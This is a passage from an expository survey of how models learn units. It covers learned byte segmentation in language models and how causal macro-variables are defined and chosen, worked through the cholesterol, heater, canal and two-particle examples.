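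Learning the boundaries helps more where spaces don't mark them well. On a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, two-level H-Net scored 66.3%, compared with 62.9% for the rule based on spaces and 59.9% for a tokenizer. On computer code, which is full of spaces and line breaks, the learned boundaries and the space-based rule had almost the same bits per byte. On human DNA, H-Net needed less than a third as much training data to match models that read single letters, but it had about twice as many parameters.

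*SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) found that H-Net had a similar advantage over tokenizers on a mixture of English, German, code and mathematics. At equal computation, H-Net averaged 40.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 36.8% for a model with a tokenizer built for the same data. With three times the computation, H-Net averaged 47.3% and the tokenizer model 44.3%.

A model can also do without boundaries. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary transformers on single bytes. These models did better than tokenizer models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ones given the same amount of computation. Running the tokenizer models' layers four times closed most of the gap at equal parameter counts, so bytes seem to help largely by giving the network more steps of computation.

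Grouping bytes also makes some information harder to use. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) tested models on tasks such as inserting and swapping letters. Among the larger models, one that processed single bytes throughout averaged 76.6%, while those that grouped bytes into words in some of their layers scored between 54.9% and 71.5%. A model with a tokenizer scored 39.7%, though it trained about three times as fast as the single-byte model.

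### Chunks and variables

Every model so far only decides where to cut. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, describe a model that also learns which units are interchangeable. Their hierarchical variable learning model starts with single symbols and repeats four steps:

1. It reads the sequence from left to right, each time taking the longest chunk it has stored that fits.
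2. It counts how often each chunk follows each other chunk.
3. If two chunks follow one another more often than chance would explain (at a significance level of 0.05), it joins them into a new chunk.
4. If several chunks occur between the same two neighbours, it groups them into a variable that stands for any of them.

Suppose a diary often contains "cold wind today" and "cold rain today". The model can build the chunks "wind" and "rain", group them into a variable W, and store "cold W today" as one longer chunk. Joining letters into "wind" only regroups the text, but replacing "wind" with W coarsens it, because W does not record whether the word was "wind" or "rain". Wu and colleagues find that their model's later chunks cover more of a sequence but leave more of its details unspecified.

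For comparison with the model, 112 people memorised sequences of 12 colours. One group saw the same sequence in all 40 training trials. For the other group, three positions varied at random among three colours and the remaining nine stayed fixed. Both groups then had to recall new sequences with the same three variable positions, and the group that had trained with variation was faster.

People took longer to recall sequences to which the model assigned lower probability, with a correlation of 0.86 in training and 0.7 on the new sequences. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because people get faster with practice and any model that learns will assign the sequences higher probability over time. A version of the model that forms chunks but no variables also did better on the new sequences after the varied training, so the result is weak evidence that people form variables. GPT-2, Llama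 2 and Llama 3 did not benefit from the varied training, though newer language models might.

A later comparison raises doubts about whether people use the boundaries that chunking models predict. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), people slowed down at the boundaries predicted by two rival models, as they might when starting a new unit. But they sped up at the boundaries predicted by a chunking model, which were much closer together.

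### Choices that remain

A model that reads bytes still depends on how each script is encoded. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi letter. In Hindi, a vowel sign continues the current written character, while a consonant letter usually starts a new one, yet both begin with the same byte. A model that sees only one byte ahead therefore cannot distinguish them. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) reports an error rate of 8.76% for small boundary predictors trained on 17 South and Southeast Asian languages in UTF-8. A shorter encoding that puts the most informative byte first reduced the error to 0.06%. Reversing its byte order raised the error to 8.62%, so the improvement came from the byte order rather than the shorter length.

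The researcher also chooses how long the units should be, and prediction scores may be of little help in choosing. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) trained H-Nets with target lengths of 7, 8 and 9 bytes, and all scored about 0.828 bits per byte.

Making units longer can remove particular kinds of unit. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) examined a Byte Latent Transformer on worked mathematics problems. At the model's usual setting, about a quarter of all bytes started a unit, including 79% of the bytes where a calculated result began. When only about a tenth of bytes could start a unit, the share for results fell to 16%, and accuracy on those results fell from 76.8% to 19.0%. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) attributes the loss of these boundaries to the equals sign, which makes it clear that a number comes next. A choice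 among ten digits has at most 3.3 bits of entropy, while the first letter of a word can have more, so a rule based on entropy puts its few boundaries at words. Adding boundaries where results were likely to begin raised accuracy to 50.9%, but no alternative rule beat entropy in more than one of six domains. These tests changed the boundaries after the model had been trained, so a model trained with long units might do better.

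Researchers also have to choose the number of levels. Shah and colleagues tried one to four and settled on two, because deeper models were harder to train and brought little further benefit at the sequence lengths they used.

The training objective also affects where a model places boundaries, and it can train the model to copy an existing tokenizer. Bolmo is a method for converting a trained language model into one that reads bytes, and its first stage trains the new model to reproduce the old tokenizer's boundaries. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) found that the resulting boundaries barely differ from the tokenizer's. Kim found that a converted version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B kept at least 97% of the original boundaries in each of 18 languages.

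### Do different models find the same units?

Neitemeier and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models can predict text about equally well while dividing it into different units. They measured how strongly boundaries favour difficult places by dividing the average difficulty of the bytes predicted at boundaries by the average over all bytes. They compared H-Net with their own variant, SOMBRERO, which has an extra training term that rewards boundaries at difficult bytes. The larger versions of the two models used the same data and computation, and had nearly equal average unit lengths (4.59 and 4.60 bytes) and prediction scores (0.6126 and 0.6128 bits per byte). But the ratio was 2.0 for H-Net and 3.1 for SOMBRERO, so their boundaries almost certainly differ a great deal.

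Different methods place some of the same boundaries. In English, H-Net and the entropy rule both tend to mark the edges of words. Wang and colleagues found traces of similar units in a byte transformer that has no mechanism for making them. When it copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. They also replaced the byte vectors in seven of its 28 layers with averages over short spans, without retraining, and performance stayed close to normal. A separate byte model chose the spans, so the transformer can work with such units but may not form exactly the same ones itself.

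The random start can also affect where a model places boundaries. *Hierarchical Regime-Conditioned Dynamics for Spatiotemporal Graphs* (2026) tested this with a model that divides recordings made over time into periods of different behaviour. Across five random starts, pairs of runs put 98% of moments in matching periods on one dataset and 96% on a basketball dataset. Agreement was lower on human movement, where one motion passes smoothly into the next. The two lamps and the random walk showed the same contrast. Every perfect condensation of the separate sensors recovers the lamps, whereas an analyst can cut the random walk almost anywhere. Learned boundaries are therefore likely to be more repeatable where the data change abruptly, as at the edge of an English word, than where the change is gradual.

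## Building causal variables from finer measurements

A unit that helps a model predict the next byte may not help anyone decide what to change. A well-known example from medicine is total cholesterol, which adds together LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease in some diet experiments and raised it in others. The results differed because the diets had changed LDL and HDL in different ways.

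### One total, two effects

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium if one is low and the other high. The last column gives a second version of the example, in which only the total affects the heart.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease | Risk if only the total matters |
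|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease in the first version. A doctor cannot use that figure to predict what will happen if a treatment brings a patient's total to medium. The risk becomes 10% if the treatment leaves the patient with high HDL and low LDL, and 80% if it leaves them with low HDL and high LDL. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because a trial of one drug gives a single figure and does not show that another drug would give a different one.

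In the second version, both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 30%, so the total has a definite effect on the heart. Its effect on other diseases can still be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines give the example of a disease that affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. A standard causal discovery algorithm, which assumes that it doesn't matter how someone sets a variable, would return the result that changing the total has no effect on this disease. A version that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell".

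Many everyday variables have the same defect. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) ask how today's outdoor temperature affects tomorrow's. Warming only the air around the thermometer would have almost no effect on tomorrow's temperature, while warming the whole region would have a large one. The local and regional temperatures nearly always agree in a weather log, so the log gives no reason to distinguish them. Similarly, a strict speed limit may reduce traffic on one road by pushing drivers onto others, whereas better public transport would reduce it without diverting them.

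### Merging states that have the same effects

One remedy is to start from fine measurements and merge only those states that lead to the same results. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, turn this into a definition. Let $i$ be a complete micro-state of the cause, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and let $j$ be a complete micro-state of the effect, such as the activity of every recorded neuron. Write $\text{man}(i)$ for setting the cause to $i$ from outside. Two states of the cause are equivalent if

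$$P(j \mid \text{man}(i_1)) = P(j \mid \text{man}(i_2)) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Each group of equivalent states becomes one value of the causal macro-variable. In the first version of the cholesterol example, all four combinations have different risks, so this rule keeps them separate instead of combining them into the total. In the second version, it merges the two medium combinations, which gives the total. In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt calls a total that combines opposite effects "over-aggregated".

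A matching rule applies to effects. Two states of the effect are equivalent if

$$P(j_1 \mid \text{man}(i)) = P(j_2 \mid \text{man}(i)) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The result of this second rule depends on how the instrument divides the effect. Suppose an observer records a day's rain as either "morning" or "afternoon", and afternoon rain is twice as likely as morning rain, whatever the cause. The rule keeps the two entries separate because their probabilities differ, even though the difference between them carries no information about the cause. If the observer moved the dividing time so that both entries were equally likely, the rule would merge them.

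Chalupka and colleagues' algorithm applies the two rules to experimental data:

1. Estimate the probability of each effect after each setting of the cause.
2. Describe each state of the cause by the probabilities it gives to all the effects, and each effect by its probabilities under all the causes.
3. Cluster the causes that have similar descriptions, then do the same for the effects.
4. Count how often each cluster of causes leads to each cluster of effects, and merge clusters with similar counts.
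5. Train a classifier to assign new states to the clusters.

They tested the algorithm on 100 simulated neurons, half of which respond to images. A horizontal bar makes these neurons fire in a single pulse, and a vertical bar makes them fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other half don't respond to the images but fire in a rhythm of their own half the time. Given 10,000 images and the responses to them, with the neurons in shuffled order, the algorithm recovered the four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and the four kinds of response. Clustering the responses by appearance would have split each kind of response in two, according to whether the irrelevant neurons were firing in rhythm.

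The test was easier because Chalupka and colleagues knew which features mattered and made 2,500 images of each kind. An experimenter who doesn't know the features has to choose a broad range of images and hope that the features appear among them.

To get a simpler description than four causes and four effects, researchers can also ignore part of the effect and apply the merging rule to the causes again. If they ignore the rhythm, the cause of the pulse is whether the image has a horizontal bar. The presence of a vertical bar does not qualify as a cause of the pulse, because the probability of a pulse after adding one is either 0 or 0.8, depending on whether the image also has a horizontal bar. Almost no possible systems allow such a simplification, so Chalupka and colleagues regard finding one as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms.

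### From observations to a few experiments

Experiments are expensive, so an analyst often has only observations. Applied to observations, the same rule gives an observational partition, which merges $i_1$ and $i_2$ if $P(j \mid i_1) = P(j \mid i_2)$ for every $j$. This partition can separate values that have the same causal effect.

Eberhardt illustrates this with images that contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and a viewer who responds in one of two ways. Of the two bars, only the horizontal one affects the response. The vertical bar predicts the response because a hidden cause influences both. In observational data, the probability of the first response is 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0, depending on the image, so the observational partition has four classes. When an experimenter chooses the image, the hidden cause no longer influences what it contains, and only two probabilities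 remain, 0.83 and 0.17, so the causal partition has two classes.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that, for systems of this form, the causal partition almost always merges classes of the observational partition without splitting any. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences, such as the case Soares and colleagues describe, where a hidden common cause exactly cancels a real effect, so that states with different effects look alike in the data.

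The theorem can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. An analyst can first find the observational classes, then run one experiment for each class and merge the classes that give the same result. In Eberhardt's example, four experiments would be enough, however many different images there are. The proof assumes discrete variables and no feedback from the effect to the cause.

### Finding El Niño without looking for it

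El Niño is a recurring warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) tested whether a method could find both from detailed maps of sea surface temperature and zonal (east–west) wind along the equator, without information about past El Niño or La Niña events. The method grouped the maps by how wind patterns relate to temperature patterns, and both phenomena appeared among the resulting groups, or macro-states.

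Two simpler methods, clustering the temperature maps alone and clustering the temperature and wind maps together, did not find El Niño. The results from the simulated neurons suggest that they failed because clustering by appearance picks up the most prominent patterns in the data, which may have little to do with the relation between wind and temperature.

The result is good evidence that the method can find a variable scientists already consider important, but weaker evidence that the variable is causal. Nobody set the winds or the sea temperatures, so the states come from an observational partition, and some distinctions between them could reflect a common cause. The researchers also chose the region and chose to relate wind to sea temperature; the method determined only which maps to merge.

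Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt's theory assumes that no single measured state already combines conditions with different effects. They call what happens when one does an open question. In the cholesterol example, if a laboratory reports only the total, "medium" is a single state, and no clustering can separate the patients at 10% risk from those at 80%. An experiment would give a figure between the two, depending on which treatments the experimenter happened to use.

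### Intervene then summarise, or summarise then intervene

Rubenstein and colleagues start from two models that somebody already has, one detailed and one coarse, and ask whether they agree about interventions. Let $\tau$ be the rule that summarises a micro-state, such as taking an average. Let $\omega$ match each allowed intervention $i$ on the micro-variables with one on the macro-variables. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

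$$\tau\big(P_{\text{micro}}^{\text{do}(i)}\big) = P_{\text{macro}}^{\text{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed } i.$$

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome (left) must give the same probabilities as summarising the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model (right).

Suppose two heaters warm three rooms. Each kilowatt from heater 1 warms the rooms by 2, 1 and 0 °C, and each kilowatt from heater 2 warms them by 0, 1 and 2 °C. The macro-variables are the average power of the heaters and the average warming of the rooms. The table compares this case with one where heater 2 is half as effective.

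| Power of heaters 1 and 2 (kW) | Average power | Rooms, equal heaters | Average | Rooms, weak heater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 2 | 8, 4, 0 | 4 °C | 8, 4, 0 | 4 °C |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 °C | 4, 3, 2 | 3 °C |
| 0, 4 | 2 | 0, 4, 8 | 4 °C | 0, 2, 4 | 2 °C |

When the heaters are equally effective, an average power of 2 kW always warms the rooms by an average of 4 °C, so average power and average warming form a consistent causal model. If one heater is weaker than the others, the average warming also depends on how the power is divided among them. Setting the average power to 2 kW then has no definite effect, just as setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect.

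Rubenstein and colleagues prove the general rule for linear models with $n$ causes and $m$ effects. Averaging is consistent if every cause has the same total effect, $a$, across all the effects. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the slope in the coarse model as $an/m$. Each equal heater adds a total of 3 °C per kilowatt across the rooms, so the slope is $3 \times 2 / 3 = 2$ °C per kilowatt of average power. The rule applies only to the averages, and the first room can warm by anything from 0 to 8 °C at the same average power.

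Consistency also depends on which interventions the models allow. If a single dial always gives both heaters the same power, the weak heater causes no ambiguity, and each kilowatt of average power warms the rooms by an average of 1.5 °C. The theorem covers interventions that set both heaters at once, but not those that set one and leave the other to vary. Setting only one heater does not fix the average, so the coarse model has no matching intervention.

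The definition has two further requirements. First, every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that somebody could carry it out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. If a person can remove one light bulb and then a second in the detailed model, the coarse model must allow the second step to follow the first. Without this requirement, an untouched system could match a coarse model in which somebody has intervened.

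Exact transformations can change the shape of a causal graph. Rubenstein and colleagues consider linear processes in which each variable affects others one step later, so every arrow points forward in time. If the process is summarized by the state it settles into, the consistent coarse model can have two variables that affect each other. Whether the graph contains a loop therefore depends on whether its variables are momentary readings or long-run values.

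### Stricter tests

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. If two unrelated models each have only one possible state and allow no interventions, each is an exact transformation of the other. They propose a series of stricter definitions.

| Definition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The models must agree for every probability distribution over background conditions |
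| Abstraction | The summary itself determines which interventions match, and every macro-state must come from some micro-state |
| Strong abstraction | People must be able to set any macro-variables to any values |
| Constructive abstraction | Each macro-variable must summarise its own separate set of micro-variables |

A uniform transformation is still too weak, as two models of a pair of weather stations show. In one model, the valley station copies the hill station, and an experimenter may set only the hill. In the other, the stations are unconnected, and an experimenter may only set both to the same value. The stations agree after every allowed intervention in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though only one has a causal arrow. The definition of abstraction rules this out because, if the summary leaves the stations' values unchanged, setting only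 the hill in one model must correspond to setting only the hill in the other, not both stations.

Strong abstraction requires that macro-variables can be set independently. Macro-variables built from overlapping groups of data can fail this test. In a picture of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, for example, one macro-variable could count the black pixels in the upper half and another those in the left half. Both counts include the upper left quarter, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too. The two counts therefore fail the test. Beckers and Halpern show that a single count of the black pixels in the combined area of the two halves passes.

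But a useful summary can fail the strong test too. Kinetic and potential energy are among the most successful variables in physics, and both depend on an object's mass. Setting only the mass changes both energies but leaves every combination of them possible, so it matches no intervention on the energies. The energies pass the weaker test for an abstraction if experimenters always set mass, speed and height together. It therefore seems wrong to treat the strictest definition as the mark of a good variable, because it identifies variables that people can set freely and separately, and scientists also want other things from variables.

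### Two averages with no fixed direction

Averaging can also leave it unclear which variable is the cause. In Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example, $X_1$ affects $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ affects $X_2$. The equations are $Y_1 = X_1$ and $X_2 = Y_2$, and the macro-variables are the averages

$$\bar X = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}, \qquad \bar Y = \frac{Y_1 + Y_2}{2}.$$

For example, two canals might connect a western and an eastern town. Canal 1 flows east and canal 2 flows west, and each carries all its pollution from one end to the other. $\bar X$ is the average pollution at the western ends, and $\bar Y$ is the average at the eastern ends. The table shows the effect of adding 4 units of pollution.

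| Where the pollution enters | Change in western average | Change in eastern average |
|---|---|---|
| Canal 1, west end ($X_1$) | +2 | +2 |
| Canal 1, east end ($Y_1$) | 0 | +2 |
| Canal 2, east end ($Y_2$) | +2 | +2 |
| Canal 2, west end ($X_2$) | +2 | 0 |

A person who can reach only canal 1 finds that changing the western average changes the eastern one, while the eastern average can change without affecting the western one. They would naturally conclude that western pollution causes eastern pollution. A person who can reach only canal 2 concludes the opposite. Someone who only takes measurements sees two averages that are always equal, and has no evidence about which affects the other.

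Even with access to both canals, the effect of raising the western average by 2 units depends on how the change is divided between them. Adding 4 units at the west end of canal 1 raises the eastern average by 2, while adding them at the west end of canal 2 leaves it unchanged. Removing 4 units from the west end of canal 1 and adding 8 at the west end of canal 2 lowers the eastern average by 2.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that which of two such variables is the cause depends on what people can change as well as on the system itself. They propose defining the direction of causation relative to a list of elementary actions. $X$ causes $Y$ if every action on the list either changes $X$ while preserving the relation between $X$ and $Y$, or preserves $X$ while changing that relation. For a person at canal 1, adding pollution at the west end keeps the two averages equal, and adding it at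 the east end makes them unequal without changing the western average. By this definition, the western average causes the eastern one.

This can produce odd results. Suppose the only actions on an urn are to swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and to add or remove a red ball. A swap changes the number of blue balls but not the total, while adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls then causes the number of red ones. If the second kind of action added or removed blue balls instead, the direction of causation would reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this dependence on context may be worrying, but see no way to avoid it where a system's inner workings do not determine what an action affects.

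One objection is that the canals have a definite causal structure. Water flows east in one and west in the other, whoever has access to them, and only the averages lack a direction. This is a good reason to go back to the finer variables when they are available. But nobody has a full list of the micro-variables behind quantities such as gross national product, and economists still need to discuss the effects of policies. In such cases they can at least state which policy they mean.

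### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, allow a trade-off between simplicity and causal control. Their method looks for a summary $T$ of the variables $X$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I_c(Y \mid \text{do}(T)).$$

The first term measures how much information the summary keeps about $X$. The second, $I_c$, measures how much setting $T$ reduces uncertainty about the outcome $Y$. A larger $\beta$ favours control over compression. If the analyst requires full control and allows $T$ as many values as there are causal classes, the result is the grouping of causes that Chalupka and colleagues define.

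A coarser summary merges states with different effects, so the method needs a rule for what "setting $T$" means. Simoes and colleagues assign a probability to each micro-state and average over those that $T$ merges. With equal probabilities, which they use in practice, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease risk of 45%, halfway between the merged states' risks of 10% and 80%. If the probabilities matched the population instead, the risk would be 61%. The rule gives a definite effect, but it assumes a mix of ways to reach medium cholesterol that may not match any particular doctor's practice.

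The method can also show that a familiar measure, total cholesterol, is the wrong summary. If the four combinations of HDL and LDL are weighted equally and $T$ may have three values, the merger with the smallest loss joins the two states with risks of 40% and 30%. In one of these states HDL and LDL are both low, and in the other both are high. Total cholesterol separates these two states and merges the two whose risks differ most.

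Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems, using observations and a known set of variables that accounts for confounding. When they required full control, it found the correct summary in 100%, 98% and 95% of runs on the three problems. The hardest problem had four possible mutations in a mouse gene. The method reduced their 16 combinations to four groups. It ignored a mutation with no effect on body mass and detected that another matters only when two others are both present. A version that used ordinary mutual information failed when there was confounding.

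Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, unify many of the definitions of consistency in one equation. They use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Let $Q_L$ be a question put to the detailed model, such as the effect of an intervention, and $Q_H$ the matching question for the coarse model. The models are consistent if

$$Q_H \circ \tau = \tau \circ Q_L,$$

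where the step on the right of each $\circ$ comes first. Summarising the input and then using the coarse model must give the same result as using the detailed model and then summarising the output. Exact transformations and constructive abstractions are both special cases, as are several definitions that researchers use to interpret neural networks.

The definitions differ in which model they start from when matching questions. An *upward* abstraction starts with concrete interventions on the micro-variables and finds a coarse counterpart for those that have one. A *downward* abstraction starts with each question about the coarse model and finds a detailed version of it. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental, although most earlier work uses the upward one. They also introduce a stricter requirement, that each separate mechanism of the coarse model must match a part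 of the detailed model. Two models can fail this requirement even if they agree on the results of every intervention. It is an open question how many of the abstractions scientists use would meet it.

These definitions test a proposed set of macro-variables. In *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (November 2026) instead ask how to complete a partial set. Suppose an analyst wants to know how road traffic affects air pollution and has detailed weather data. Air pressure affects rain and wind, which each affect both traffic and pollution. The analyst needs further macro-variables to account for these common causes.

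The analyst can add the missing common causes in at least two ways. One is to combine rain and wind into a single variable, "bad weather". The other is to keep rain and wind separate and add air pressure as a third variable, because it is a common cause of both. Both sets are minimal, meaning that dropping any of the new variables would leave a hidden common cause. Some of the systems that Massidda and colleagues simulated had more than 10,000 such sets.

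Data can rule out some of the choices. In a linear model, rain and wind can belong to the same macro-variable only if their direct effects are proportional. If a unit of rain reduces traffic by 2 and pollution by 1, and a unit of wind reduces them by 4 and 2, then "rain plus twice the wind" captures both effects. If a unit of wind instead reduces pollution by 6, this sum is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, because the same value can have different effects on pollution depending on the mix of rain and wind.

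More than one partition can satisfy these constraints. If rain and wind have proportional effects, the analyst may merge them but does not have to. Merging every set of variables whose effects look proportional can also be a mistake, because the variables may have different effects on some other new macro-variable. Massidda and colleagues therefore add a condition that, roughly, forbids separate new macro-variables from having proportional effects. They prove that at most one set of macro-variables meets this condition, and that their algorithm finds this set if its estimates of the effects are exact. In the traffic example, the condition selects "bad weather". The condition is a preference for merging wherever possible, and an analyst could reject it without contradicting the traffic data.

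The algorithm also needs to know the causal graph of the micro-variables. In simulations that met the condition, it recovered the exact groups in at least 93% of runs with 20,000 samples, as long as each macro-variable combined no more than three micro-variables. With 50,000 samples, the average across all simulations was 99%. Nearly all the mistakes split a true macro-variable into several smaller ones. These finer sets still accounted for the common causes, so they gave only slightly worse estimates of the effect of treatment on outcome. An accurate estimate of a causal effect is therefore little evidence that an analyst has found the right variables.

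## One system described by rival sets of causal variables

Total cholesterol is a poor causal variable because it discards the difference between HDL and LDL. But two sets of variables can lead to different causal graphs even when neither discards any information.

Suppose a river passes a dam and then a town. Let $A$ be the flow at the dam and $E$ the water that streams add further down, and suppose the two are independent. The flow at the town is

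$$B = A + E.$$

An analyst who records $A$ and $B$ will draw an arrow from $A$ to $B$, because releasing more water at the dam raises the flow at the town. A second analyst records $A$ and the difference $B - A$, which equals $E$. The dam does not affect $E$, so the second graph has no arrow. Either pair can be calculated from the other. For example, if the flow is 30 at the dam and 50 at the town, the difference is 20.

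The analysts agree about how the river behaves, so both predict that releasing another 10 units at the dam will bring the flow at the town to 60. They disagree about how to raise $A$ while holding the other variable fixed. The second analyst only has to open the gates, but the first would also have to pump 10 units out of the river before it reached the town.

### Two particles and four variables

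Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives a less obvious example. Two particles sit on a line at positions $P_1$ and $P_2$, which are independent and have equal variance. They stay where they are unless somebody moves them. Two mixtures describe the same system:

$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

Solving for the positions gives $P_1 = (2C - D)/3$ and $P_2 = (2D - C)/3$. The table shows two interventions on particles that start at 2 and 3.

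| Action | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Move particle 1 to 0 and leave particle 2 alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set $C$ to 4 and leave $D$ alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both mixtures, and changing one mixture alone requires moving both particles. How a move translates into mixture values also depends on where the other particle is. If particle 2 had started at 5, moving particle 1 to 0 would have given $C = 5$ and $D = 10$.

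$C$ and $D$ have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and nothing affects both. The positions do not count as common causes, because $C$ and $D$ are only another way of reporting the positions at the same moment. Most causal discovery methods assume that two variables are correlated only if one affects the other or they share a cause. That assumption is false for $C$ and $D$, so an analyst who relies on it will look for a cause that does not exist.

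Spirtes suggests also allowing the explanation that correlated variables are mixtures of independent ones. This repairs the rule but makes it much less useful. In a linear model with Gaussian variables, mixing can account for any correlation, so a correlation alone would no longer be evidence of a causal link.

Mixing can also turn a single arrow into a loop. Spirtes starts with a system in which $A$ affects $B$ and nothing flows back:

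$$A = e_A, \qquad B = 3A + e_B,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent background influences. With $C = 2A + B$ and $D = A + 2B$, the equations become

$$C = D - e_C, \qquad D = \tfrac{4}{3}C + \tfrac{1}{3}e_D,$$

where $e_C = 2e_A + e_B$ and $e_D = e_A + 2e_B$. Now $C$ depends on $D$, $D$ depends on $C$, and the background influences are correlated. In an ordinary feedback loop with these numbers, every trip round the loop would multiply a disturbance by 4/3, so it would grow without limit. This system settles almost at once, because the loop comes only from the choice of variables. Spirtes knew of no algorithm in 2007 that could reliably recover graphs with both loops and correlated influences.

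Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear models in general. The algebra is short. If a system obeys $x = Mx + e$, where the matrix $M$ holds the strengths of the arrows, and $T$ is any reversible mixing, then the new variables $y = Tx$ obey

$$y = (TMT^{-1})\,y + Te.$$

This is another linear model. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, which determine whether repeated effects die away, so the system settles under both descriptions or neither.

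### Green and grue

The title of Eberhardt's paper refers to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds not examined before 2050.

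When each of two pairs can be defined in terms of the other, the form of the definitions does not show which pair is basic. The definition of "grue" contains a date, but so would the definition of "green" given by a person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen": "grue if first examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". That person would think green was the artificial colour. Similarly, the positions are mixtures of $C$ and $D$, so the fact that $C$ and $D$ are mixtures of the positions does not show that they are artificial.

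The analogy is imperfect because people can settle the dispute about emeralds by waiting until 2050, while no experiment can settle the dispute about the particles. Both descriptions of the particles give the same prediction for any completely specified action. Their predictions differ only when an instruction is incomplete, such as "change $C$". *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out a similar gap in causal models generally. A model implies what will happen if somebody sets $B$ to 5, but it may be unclear which real actions count as doing that.

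### Which variables people can change

Eberhardt considers two ways to choose between such sets of variables. One is to prefer variables that people can set, and the other is to prefer the simpler causal system.

The first idea works well for the particles. Moving particle 1 takes one push in one place, but changing $C$ alone requires moving both particles at once, by amounts that depend on both their positions. Spirtes notes that coordinating this across a distance would require a signal faster than light, so no mechanism could do it reliably. Predicting the effects of changing $C$ alone would therefore be of little use.

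Spirtes nevertheless rejects this as a general test. A prediction about changing $C$ alone would still be correct if the change happened by coincidence. More seriously, people often do not know which variables their actions change. One drug might lower LDL without changing HDL, while another might lower total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. For a doctor with only the second drug, the total and the difference are the variables that can be set separately.

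The argument from distance also fails when the variables are not in separate places. Inflation and gross domestic product describe the same economy, and psychological traits describe the same person. In economics and psychology, which variables people can change separately depends on their tools, as in Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example of the two canals.

### Preferring the simpler graph

In both of Spirtes's examples, the worse variables complicate the causal graph, adding a correlation without a cause in one case and a loop in the other. A complicated graph may therefore be a sign of poorly chosen variables. Simple graphs are also easier to learn from data.

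But a rule that always favours the simplest graph would remove real causes. For the river, it would lead an analyst to choose $A$ and $B - A$, because a graph with no arrows is simpler than a graph with one. A similar change of variables removes every arrow from any linear model with no loops and independent background influences, since an analyst can take those influences as the variables. In Spirtes's second example, they are $A$ and $B - 3A$.

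The empty graph is accurate but not much use to the town's residents. They care about $B$, and the dam's effect on them now appears only in the formula that computes $B$ from the other two variables. Choosing the variables that give the simplest graph may not even lead to a single set, because, as Spirtes notes, a linear Gaussian system has infinitely many sets of independent mixtures.

### Woodward's criteria and their limits

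Woodward assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. People should be able to set each variable independently of the others. Each should have definite effects, and the relationships between them should hold across a wide range of circumstances. Variables are also better if they produce a sparse causal graph and if people can actually measure and manipulate them.

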